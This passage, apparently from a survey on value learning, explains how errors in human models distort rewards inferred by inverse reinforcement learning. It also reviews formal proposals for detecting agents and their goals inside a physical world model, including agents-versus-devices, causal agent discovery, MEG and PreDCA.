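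| Centaur | Very good at predicting experimental choices | High: a 70-billion-parameter model | 10.7 million choices | None |

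## How errors in the human model change the inferred values

Every model in that table simplifies people, so each gets something about them wrong. If small errors in a human model cause only small errors in the inferred values, researchers can improve IRL by gradually making their models more accurate. But if small errors can cause large ones, even a very good model may be unsafe to rely on. Theorems support both possibilities. Much of the difference between these theorems comes from an ambiguity that exists even when the human model is exactly right.

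### Reward shaping

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. When β is known, Boltzmann choices between two drinks reveal how much better one drink is than the other. Choices made over several steps reveal less, because reward can move from one step to another without changing what the person does.

Suppose someone leaving the office can go straight home or walk through the park first. Going straight home is worth 1 to them, reaching the park is worth 2, and the walk from the park to home is worth nothing. The route through the park is better by 1, so under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 they take it 73% of the time. Now assign a number Φ(s) to each place and change the reward for every step:

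$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This addition, known as reward shaping or potential shaping, is the same kind that cancelled out for the physical reward. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 100 for the park and 0 for the office and home, reaching the park adds 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the reward. Leaving the park subtracts 100 one step later, which is also worth 90 when discounted back to the office, so the two changes cancel.

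| Reward function | Office to home | Office to park | Park to home | Total through the park, γ = 0.9 | Total through the park, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Φ(park) = 100 | 1 | 92 | −100 | 2 | −3 |
| Φ(park) = −100 | 1 | −88 | 100 | 2 | 7 |

With γ = 0.9, all three reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so no amount of watching would tell us whether this person mildly enjoys the park, loves arriving and hates leaving, or dreads arriving and loves leaving.

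In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the Boltzmann rule leaves exactly two ambiguities in the inferred reward function if everything else about the model is correct. One is shaping, and the other arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a late coffee has a one-in-three chance of causing a bad night. The average reward is −3.3 if a bad night is worth −10 and a quiet one 0. It is also −3.3 if a bad night after coffee is worth +10 and a quiet one −10, so both reward functions predict the same choices.

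Both ambiguities are harmless while the machine acts in the environment where it learned, because the compatible reward functions all rank policies in the same order. They can cause harm when the environment changes. For example, if a bench is added to the park and sitting on it is worth nothing, then under the second reward function in the table the person would sit there for ever to avoid the −100 for leaving.

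A perfect-optimiser model leaves more of a person's preferences undetermined. If someone always makes tea when they could have had coffee or water, we learn that they like tea best, but not whether they prefer coffee to water.

An extra assumption can remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one from van der Laan and colleagues, in which the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This identifies the reward exactly. Similarly, knowing that the walk home from the park is worth nothing would exclude both shaped reward functions in the table. But the observer can't learn that from the person's choices, so it has to come from another source.

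### What each model tolerates

To define robustness, let g be the rule that people really follow and f the rule that the observer assumes. A person with reward function R* behaves as g(R*), and the observer looks for a reward function R_h that would explain this behaviour under the assumed rule:

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call an assumed human model f robust to the true model g if the inferred reward function R_h is always equivalent to the true one, R*. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, under a stronger standard, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f leads to an equivalent reward function when f is correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under f.

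| Assumed model | When the best policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann chooser | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum-entropy chooser | No simple condition is known | The person follows the same rule, with any weight on randomness |

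(A maximum-entropy chooser maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.)

The Boltzmann model tolerates errors better than the other two. An observer using it can still identify a person's favourite option if the person chooses that option most often. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but keeps the coffee on a high shelf. They make tea 60% of the time, drink water 30% and make coffee 10%. The observer correctly infers that tea is their favourite, but would give them water if the tea ran out, because they choose water more often than coffee. The observer would get the favourite wrong for the coffee lover who takes the front tin on most mornings, because that person's most frequent choice isn't coffee.

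A wrong β is harmless if the person's real β is the same in every state, because the error then only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scaling factor as the real β divided by the assumed one. If people choose their medicines carefully and their drinks carelessly, an observer who assumes one β for both will exaggerate how much they care about medicines compared with drinks.

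### Wrong discount rates and wrong beliefs

Errors in the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are harder to tolerate. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that, for almost any sensible human model, either error removes the guarantee of recovering the correct optimal policies. They suspected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give similar policies, but left the question for later work.

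*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions to measure how much errors in the human model change the inferred reward. The distance ignores differences in shaping, scale and how reward is spread over uncertain results. Reward functions that rank policies identically have distance 0, those that rank them in opposite orders have distance 1, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 0.5. A small distance between the inferred reward and the person's true reward guarantees that a machine pursuing the inferred reward gives the person nearly as much as they could have had.

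They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. In the park example, suppose the person has the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, but the observer assumes 0.9. All three reward functions fit perfectly at 0.9, so the observer might settle on the second. If a machine then plans with that reward function and the person's real discount factor, the route through the park totals −3, so the machine takes them straight home. An error of 0.001 can have the same effect if Φ(park) is above 1,000.

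The same limit of 0.5 holds for errors about what actions lead to, including cases where the person's own beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone thinks a late coffee has a two-in-three chance of ruining the night, and values a bad night at −5 and a quiet one at 0. The observer assumes that they think the chance is one in three. Their choices then fit a value of −10 for a bad night and 0 for a quiet one, but they also fit +10 for a bad night and −10 for a quiet one. At the person's own odds, the second set of values makes the after-effects of coffee worth +3.3 on average, while the person values them at −3.3.

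Skalse and Abate also consider small deviations from the assumed choice rule. The Boltzmann rule gives tea a probability of 0.50025 if someone prefers it to coffee by 0.001, and 0.49975 if they prefer coffee by the same amount. A tiny deviation in the person's behaviour can therefore lead the observer to infer the opposite preference. This matters little when the person barely cares, but the theorem also holds if the observer considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size, because shaping can make the numbers large without strengthening the preference.

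These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward function is enough to break a guarantee. The bad ones in the examples are unusual, with large rewards that almost cancel. If no reward in the park example could exceed 10 in size, using 0.9 instead of 0.95 would shift the total through the park by at most 0.5, which is too little to change the preferred route. If we required a quiet night in the coffee example to be worth the same whatever the person drank, the observer would correctly infer that a bad night is worse than a quiet one, but would put the difference at 10, twice the real figure.

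Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions might help, but it is hard to make sure that the true one is still among them.

### A small error that ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first construct a case as bad as any in the park example. They measure the error in a human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the person's real decision rule and the model give to what the person does.

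In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the strength of their tea. A parameter θ describes what they like, with 0 for weak tea and 1 for strong. The observer assumes the person follows the Boltzmann rule. The person does, except that if their θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than under the rule to pick a strength within a tiny band around one particular value. If that value is 1 and the observer sees a person with θ below 0.001 pick it, the observer wrongly infers that θ is close to 1.

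We can make the divergence as small as we like by narrowing the band, without reducing the error in the inference. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observations. The resulting squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to apply to exactly the actions in the data. If the band is a trillionth of the scale wide, fewer than one in a thousand of the person's choices fall in it, so an observer who saw a few dozen cups would almost certainly notice a taste for weak tea.

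### When the damage stays in proportion

The hopeful theorem requires the human model and the person's real choice rule to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as a parameter moves away from the value that best fits a choice, the fit gets worse at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. Then

$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{KL divergence}$$

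where θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ the inferred one. With plenty of data, the reason is simple. At the true parameter, the model fits the person's behaviour worse than a perfect model would by exactly the KL divergence. The best-fitting parameter can't improve on a perfect model, so it gains at most that much. And since the fit falls away like a parabola, the best-fitting parameter can't be far from the true one.

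Suppose someone prefers tea by 1, so the Boltzmann rule predicts they make tea 73% of the time, but they actually make it 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.013. If preferences lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.49. The observer infers a preference of 1.39, so the actual error is 0.39. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so to halve the bound on the error we have to cut the divergence to a quarter.

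Log-concavity fails if raising a reward can make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found this in a three-by-three grid, where going up was the best move when θ was below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

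where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, this comes to 500, which is far too large to guarantee anything. So the case for optimism about realistic biases depends on the experiments.

### Lava, lunar landers and ten people

In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth θ = 3, avoiding lava. They could instead stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The person either underestimated that chance or discounted the future too steeply. The observer assumed they did neither and searched 64 values of θ between 1 and 4.

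The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. θ was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated person misjudged the engines' power or was still learning to play. Each dataset contained 10,000 observations.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 real people and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to underestimate the effect of gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers first gave the observer a model of a nearly perfect player, then mixed in more and more of the imitation. In all these experiments, human models closer to the person's behaviour gave more accurate values of θ, and small divergences never caused large errors.

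This is encouraging, but the human test was easy. Mixing in the imitation moves the observer's model directly towards the right answer, but psychologists correct one bias at a time. Suppose the position of the tins makes someone choose tea more often, and a colleague who always makes coffee makes them choose tea less often, by the same amount. An observer who ignores both influences infers the right preference. If the observer then learns only about the tins, their model becomes more realistic but they infer the wrong preference.

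Each experiment also had only one unknown number, which largely explains why the two sets of theorems seem to disagree. Strong log-concavity requires the fit to get worse whichever way the reward changes. Shaping changes the reward without affecting the fit, so an observer who allows any reward for any step can never meet the condition. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward function fits best. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, since doubling every reward can change the parameters a lot without changing any preference.

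Both sets of theorems can therefore be correct. Small errors in the human model should have a limited effect on the inferred values if the observer has already reduced the question to a few meaningful quantities, such as where someone wants to land, but this is not guaranteed if the observer has to infer a reward for every step of someone's life.

### Ninety-nine boring days

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argue that a bad human model may predict well enough to go unnoticed. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model on which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could also predict day 100, but if it wrongly predicts rest on two of the other days, it is correct on only 98. An algorithm that selects models by accuracy would then choose the first model and infer that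 the person enjoys boring tasks.

One could object that a correct model should predict the details of behavior better, since people study for an exam differently from the way they read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but give an example where a similar expectation failed. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that predicted words best had no trees in them. In a newer example, Centaur outperformed psychologists' models that had explicit preferences.

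Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. Here, day 101 would be more informative than the previous 99 days, since someone who enjoyed the task would keep doing it. But the large datasets we have are mostly short records of many different people, which rarely show how anyone's plans turn out.

Some modelling errors occur before inference starts. If a video shows a pilot hitting back at an attacker by reflex, someone has to decide whether that counts as an action that reveals the pilot's values. An off-the-shelf action-recognition program would make this decision without anyone noticing. Freedman and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate discuss, found that a wrong list of the person's options can be catastrophic.

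More data of the same kind won't expose these errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people don't follow the assumed rule, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be their own. In the example of the person who makes tea 80% of the time, observing more evenings brings the estimate closer to 1.39 and shrinks its margin of error, although the real preference is 1.

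### Realism against identifiability

The obvious remedy is a richer human model. Steinhardt and Evans compare two models of Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that she plans well apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, that probability returns roughly to where it started, because the model attributes the whole episode to random slips. The richer model allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, as many people do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

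The richer model does better here by being less certain, and the uncertainty comes from having a second explanation for the same behaviour. We can see the effect exactly with the two tins. Let d be how much someone prefers tea, and let h be the pull of whichever tin stands in front, which is the tea. With β = 1,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{coffee})} = d + h$$

If the person makes tea 88% of the time, the left side is 2. An observer who leaves out h concludes that d = 2, while one who includes it learns only that d + h = 2. Raising d by 1 and lowering h by 1 changes no prediction, so including h creates a new ambiguity of the same kind as shaping, and the guarantee from log-concavity no longer holds. If the second observer starts with independent normal priors for d and h, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then even after unlimited evenings the estimate of d is 1 with a standard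 deviation of 0.71.

Swapping the tins lets us separate d from h. The log-odds become d − h, so if the person now makes tea half the time, d − h = 0. Combined with the original data, this gives d = h = 1. The simple model had overstated the preference by a factor of two, which we could not have detected from the original data alone.

Recent work adds further unknowns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, made in earlier attempts to model human error, that a person's policy stays fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a model in which how far ahead people look depends on the state they are in. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's whole picture of the world as unknown and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, which may be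 a more useful question than which reward function is true. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

More realism is therefore worth adding when evidence can separate the effects of the new part of the model from those of the person's values. That evidence might come from an experiment, such as swapping the tins, or from studies of how strongly habits affect other people. Without it, the observer can keep the habit in the model and accept a vaguer answer, or leave it out and get a precise answer that may be wrong. The vaguer answer is usually safer. In the example, it still gives a 92% probability that the person prefers tea, so a machine would make tea but have a reason to ask before throwing the coffee away.

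Mistakes about how consistently people choose do little harm if they are the same everywhere. The theorems also suggest putting more effort into modelling how people discount the future and what they believe their actions will lead to, because mistakes about either can reverse the inferred preference. Researchers often pick the discount factor more or less arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate note that even studies designed to measure it in people produce a fairly wide range of estimates.

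## Proposals for finding agents inside a physical model of the world

An observer modelling someone's beliefs and discount rate has usually already picked out that person and listed what they can do. An AI that learns its own model of the world starts with neither the person nor the list. Its model may predict rooms, bodies and kettles very well and still contain nothing marked as a person or a choice. Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* leaves open how to bias such a model towards agent-shaped models of people, and how to find agent-shaped models in a large model that already exists.

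Several mathematical definitions of agency are relevant to finding agents in a physical model. To help with IRL, a definition would need to avoid counting obedience to the laws of physics as a goal, and to pick out the person rather than one of their cells, the firm they work for or evolution. It would also need to be something a computer can apply.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two competing probability models. A device is a rule that goes directly from what a system has observed to what it does next. An agent is a goal plus a planner that usually takes the best action for that goal. The observer averages over many devices to get M_d, the probability of the recorded behaviour if the system is a device, and over many goals to get M_g, its probability if the system is an agent. If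 the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. Each device's move depended on the previous move and the kind of square in front, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path, so a lower score means a better explanation.

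| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of one point changes the odds by a factor of 2.7, so the straight run to a balloon makes an agent more than 900 times as likely as a device. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. On this path, the device scored 64.5, agents that could change their minds scored 30.3, and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1. Whether the triangle counted as an agent therefore depended on whether the researchers allowed agents to change their minds.

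The same comparison gives sensible results for everyday objects. A falling stone counts as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go counts as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

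These verdicts rely on a short list of goals. Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that considers every computer program as a device and every computable reward function as a goal, and gives shorter ones a higher prior probability. But a program can include a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a somewhat longer description. The greedy pair, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does, turns any deterministic device into an agent. The two descriptions would then stay close in length however long we watched, and we could again treat the laws of physics as a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises slow programs, which makes devices that plan less probable. The penalty doesn't apply to an agent's planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length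 of a goal. That correction seems rather arbitrary and could easily change the verdict on a thermostat.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to this approach because predicting behaviour successfully with the intentional stance doesn't reveal what causes it, and because the verdict on whether a system is an agent may vary with the observer. Orseau and colleagues accept the second point and call their probability subjective. They also assume that somebody has already separated the system from its surroundings and identified its inputs and outputs.

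### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would do nothing different in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. The paper points out that a test based only on what a system does could mistake the rock for an agent that wants to stop the water.

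The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left. It also chooses left if we make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

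The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. Kenton and colleagues show this by cutting causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. It still responds to the cheese even when getting it leads to nothing else. They also check that the response disappears when the mouse's movements have no effect, because an agent has no reason to adapt an action that changes nothing.

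We can apply the test to a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15. If we swap the heater for a cooler, the thermostat leaves it on while the temperature falls to 14, then 13. It doesn't adapt to the new effect of its action, so it isn't an agent. Turning the dial to 25 does change when the thermostat switches on, but this would happen even with the heater disconnected, because the dial controls the thermostat directly.

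The thrown ball rises 4.9 metres and follows a path of stationary action. Its supposed goal is a low value of the physicists' action, a number calculated from its path. We can't change this number without changing the path, but Kenton and colleagues require variables that can vary independently. We could therefore build a meter that displays the number after each flight, then rewire it to give its lowest reading for a flight of 7 metres. The ball would still rise 4.9 metres. If we throw it equally hard on the Moon, it rises about 30 metres, again along a path of stationary action. But gravity, like the dial, acts on the ball directly and would do so even if the flight had no further effects, so the ball fails the test.

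The physical reward function under which people prefer to fall fails for the same reason. If we put a mattress at the bottom of the stairs, someone who has already slipped falls the same way. Of the proposals here, this one gives the clearest reason to reject the laws of physics as a goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an informal criterion that also rules out the ball. Having a goal requires an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite, and a lasting state that records the choice. Nothing in a ball could store a preference for another path. A thermostat arguably meets the criterion because it has a dial.

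Applying the causal test to people is harder. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure finds the right agents assumes that every agent chooses the best action after every change. A coffee drinker who keeps reaching for the front tin for a week after someone swaps the tins doesn't do this. The proof also requires experiments on every variable. The simplest version of the procedure could need about 100 million comparisons for ten ordinary variables and ten more for their mechanisms, even with only two settings for each. Faster methods exist. An AI could also run the experiments inside its model of the world instead of on people, but it would then depend on the model being right about situations that never happened.

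### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A yes-or-no answer suits neither the thermostat nor the sleepy coffee drinker. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision among n options, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \, E_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

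Here π is the system's actual behavior, and π_β is the Boltzmann rule for the utility function U. The score is how much better π_β predicts that behavior than random guessing does, using the best-fitting β.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting Boltzmann rule also predicts 80%, and it gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate.

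MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence. This rules out the crudest form of Steiner's failure, in which an observer reports physical constants as someone's values. A person cannot affect the strength of gravity, so they score zero for wanting it to be 9.8 m/s².

Ordinary physical motion can count as goal-directed under this measure if it is described as a choice. For example, the ball could be described as choosing among four flights, whose greatest heights are 0, 3, 4.9 and 7 metres, in order to minimise action in the physics sense. It always takes the 4.9-metre flight, which has the lowest action of the four, so it scores log 4 = 1.39, the maximum for four options. By this measure, the ball is more goal-directed than a thermostat that always switches correctly between on and off, which scores 0.69.

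MacDermott and colleagues recognize the underlying problem that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions. They avoid it by considering only goals about other things, such as which squares an agent reaches. The ball's goal breaks this rule because it is calculated entirely from the ball's path, but the researcher has to notice that when choosing the variables.

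The sign of a preference is a problem here too. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. This is sensible, but it adds the normative assumption that systems tend to get what they want.

In one experiment, they measured agents that optimally crossed a windy grid towards a goal between one and four squares wide. For the true goal, the score fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because more policies reach a larger goal by luck. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score. The score it found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. An observer who took the highest-scoring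 goal to be what the agent wanted would therefore miss that it also valued the other goal squares. The search can also miss the highest-scoring function. With a single goal square, it reached only 34.3, although the true goal scores 37.8.

This grid had 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be intractable for many larger problems. Even so, researchers have started applying such measures to agents built from language models, according to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that we still lack a definition of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure them in an AI system. In the meantime, it suggests measuring how difficult a task can be before the system fails about half the time. This measures the system's capability but doesn't identify its goals.

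### Starting from physics alone

To use any of these tests, someone has to choose a system or a set of variables first. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, begins with only a cellular automaton, a world like the Game of Life. He calls any pattern on a finite set of cells a structure, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out what a structure found at a given time might want:

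$$P(u \mid \text{structure}) \propto P(\text{structure} \mid u) \times P(u)$$

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put this structure there. P(u) is the prior, which Oesterheld suggests making higher for simpler utility functions.

This explains why we don't say that people want to increase entropy, although entropy does increase around them. It would also increase around almost anything else in their place. Suppose that 1,000 structures could fill a certain space. Someone who wanted more entropy would have no reason to prefer any of them, so the probability of choosing each is 0.001. Suppose also that ten of the structures are good at making coffee, and that someone who wanted coffee would choose one of those ten 90% of the time, which gives each a probability of 0.09. If we find one of the ten, the odds are 90 to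 1 that its goal is coffee rather than entropy. A desire to follow the laws of physics explains the structure no better than a desire for entropy does, because all 1,000 structures follow those laws.

The prior could reverse this result. If the coffee goal takes seven more bits to describe, its prior is 128 times lower, and the entropy goal is favored by about 1.4 to 1. For a real person the first factor would presumably be far larger than 90, since very few arrangements of matter make coffee. But it would be larger still for the goal of having exactly this arrangement exist. Only the length of that goal's description counts against it, and the greedy pair shows that such a penalty can be too small.

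Oesterheld's purpose is ethical. He wants to state exactly what it would mean to satisfy everyone's preferences, so he adds up the utilities of all structures at all times:

$$\sum_i \sum_{\text{str}} \sum_u P(u \mid \text{str at time } i) \, u(h)$$

where h is the whole history of the world. The sum includes the person, the person's left half, each of their cells, and the person together with the kettle. Oesterheld hopes that irrelevant structures will mostly get utility functions that are the same for every history, which would make no difference to any decision. That may be acceptable in a theory about everyone's welfare, but an AI that has to serve one person needs to know which structure is theirs. The sum may also be infinite or depend on the order of its terms, and he describes the formula as "not immediately applicable".

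### Programs that pursue simple goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposes searching for programs instead of structures. In her proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), an AI would work out which programs are running in the world, find the ones that pursue goals, identify its user among them and help that user. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) describes parts of PreDCA and develops a simpler, less rigorous version.

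PreDCA uses a construction called the bridge transform to determine which programs are running. A program isn't running if everything the AI knows about the world would be consistent with the program giving a different output. For example, a pocket calculator that has just multiplied 7 by 8 shows 56, and the AI couldn't reconcile this with the multiplication giving 54. A rock beside the calculator would look the same either way, so the rock isn't running the program.

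The AI then measures how intelligently a program pursues a utility function U. It compares the program's policy with policies picked at random:

$$g = -\log_2 P(\text{a random policy does at least as well on } U)$$

The probability of U doubles with each bit of g and halves with each bit needed to describe U. The program's most likely goal is therefore a simple one that it pursues much better than chance.

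Suppose someone chooses between coffee and tea in 20 kinds of situation, and takes coffee in 18 of them. There are 2²⁰ possible policies. The table shows the formula applied to four goals.

| Supposed goal | Random policies that do at least as well | g (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 211 in 1,048,576 | 12.3 |
| Tea | nearly all | 0.0 |
| Coffee, except in those two situations | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20.0 |
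| Obeying the laws of physics | all | 0 |

The formula rules out obedience to physics because no policy could do worse, and the reversed preference for tea because the person would be pursuing it very badly. The goal with exceptions is harder to rule out. It gains 7.7 bits over plain coffee, so it wins unless the exceptions take more than that to describe. Picking two situations out of 20 takes 7.6 bits, plus some more to specify that there are two, so plain coffee wins narrowly if the person's lapses have no pattern. But if both lapses happen when the person is half asleep, "coffee unless half asleep" might need only five extra bits, and the AI would conclude that this person likes tea when they are tired.

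*Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that lower intelligence will explain people's irrationality better than a more complicated utility function would. The example suggests that this is true of haphazard mistakes but often false of systematic ones. The proposal does let researchers adjust the balance between simplicity and intelligence by trying different settings on simple test agents.

In the simpler version, the AI first trains a world model to predict its observations. An "Agentometer" and a program that recognises the user then estimate the user's policy from the model, and a "Utiliscope" turns this policy into probabilities for utility functions. Finally, the AI searches for actions that lead to futures with high utility. The estimate can draw on everything the world model has learned about people, including psychology and neuroscience, and not only on one user's observed behaviour.

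The researchers ran the calculation on a toy problem with very short lists of policies, environments and utility functions. The full version uses a simplicity prior over all computable utility functions, which no computer can calculate exactly. They say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify the programs inside a neural network's model of the world. The bridge transform solves this problem in theory, but their version omits the transform. One of them later concluded that the key difficulty in carrying out the plan was finding agents in the model and replacing them with alternatives to see what changes.

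### Picking out the person

Even a reliable goal detector would find far too many goals. *Finding Goals in the World Model* warns that the Agentometer might rate chess programs, thermometers and evolution as much more intelligent than people, and as having simpler goals. PreDCA narrows the search to precursors, the agents causally responsible for the AI's existence. This removes most thermometers and chess programs. But the company that built the AI, its engineers, their parents and evolution all contributed to the AI's existence, so the AI still has to classify the precursors to find its user.

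Evolution is particularly hard to exclude. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat counts as an agent if we include the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. The same reasoning applies to instincts. A person may not adapt an inherited fear to modern dangers, but evolution probably would over many generations, and evolution favours reproduction. Oesterheld's formula has a similar weakness, since a human body is much like what something aiming at reproduction would choose.

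The number of agents in a model can depend on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that chooses actions based on those predictions. The two parts are separate agents with different goals in a detailed model, but a single agent in a coarser model that is also accurate. By the same logic, a detailed enough model of a person might contain several agents, and a coarse enough model of an office might contain only one, the firm. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* examines when a group counts as an agent, and finds that earlier work on groups either lacks a general criterion or covers only particular fields.

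*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that whether the causal test finds an agent can depend on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues agree that their results depend on this choice. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively because a score shows only how well a particular model fits a system.

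The causal test also does not separate agents that have the same goal. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to cooperative IRL, where a person and a robot receive the same reward, it attributes all their decisions to one agent. An AI using the test to find the person it should help would identify itself and the person as a single agent.

It may be easier to show the AI whom we mean. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* asked why anyone would need such exact mathematics once they could read an AI's internal representations. We could look at which set of preferences becomes active when the AI talks to its user or watches them on camera. The commenter wondered whether the worry was that a very capable AI would stop representing the user as an agent, but pointed out that an Agentometer would then presumably fail too. This is a good objection to any detector that relies on the AI's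 own concepts. The bridge transform might still work, if anyone could compute it, because it depends on what the AI knows and not on how the AI represents that knowledge.

Pointing an AI at a person is also ambiguous. Steiner asks how simple a value-learning AI can be at the start and still learn that humans are what it is supposed to learn about. If its designers show it a video of someone making coffee, they could mean the person, the hand, a member of a household or an employee on a break. The AI would need enough examples, or enough prior knowledge of people, to work out which they meant.

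## Whether there is one correct way to model a person

An AI that knows whom it should serve can still describe that person in many ways. People also describe themselves in different ways. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is dividing his day into activities such as dancing, playing computer games and taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. He sees these as two models of himself, each with its own states and preferences, and thinks neither is the correct one.

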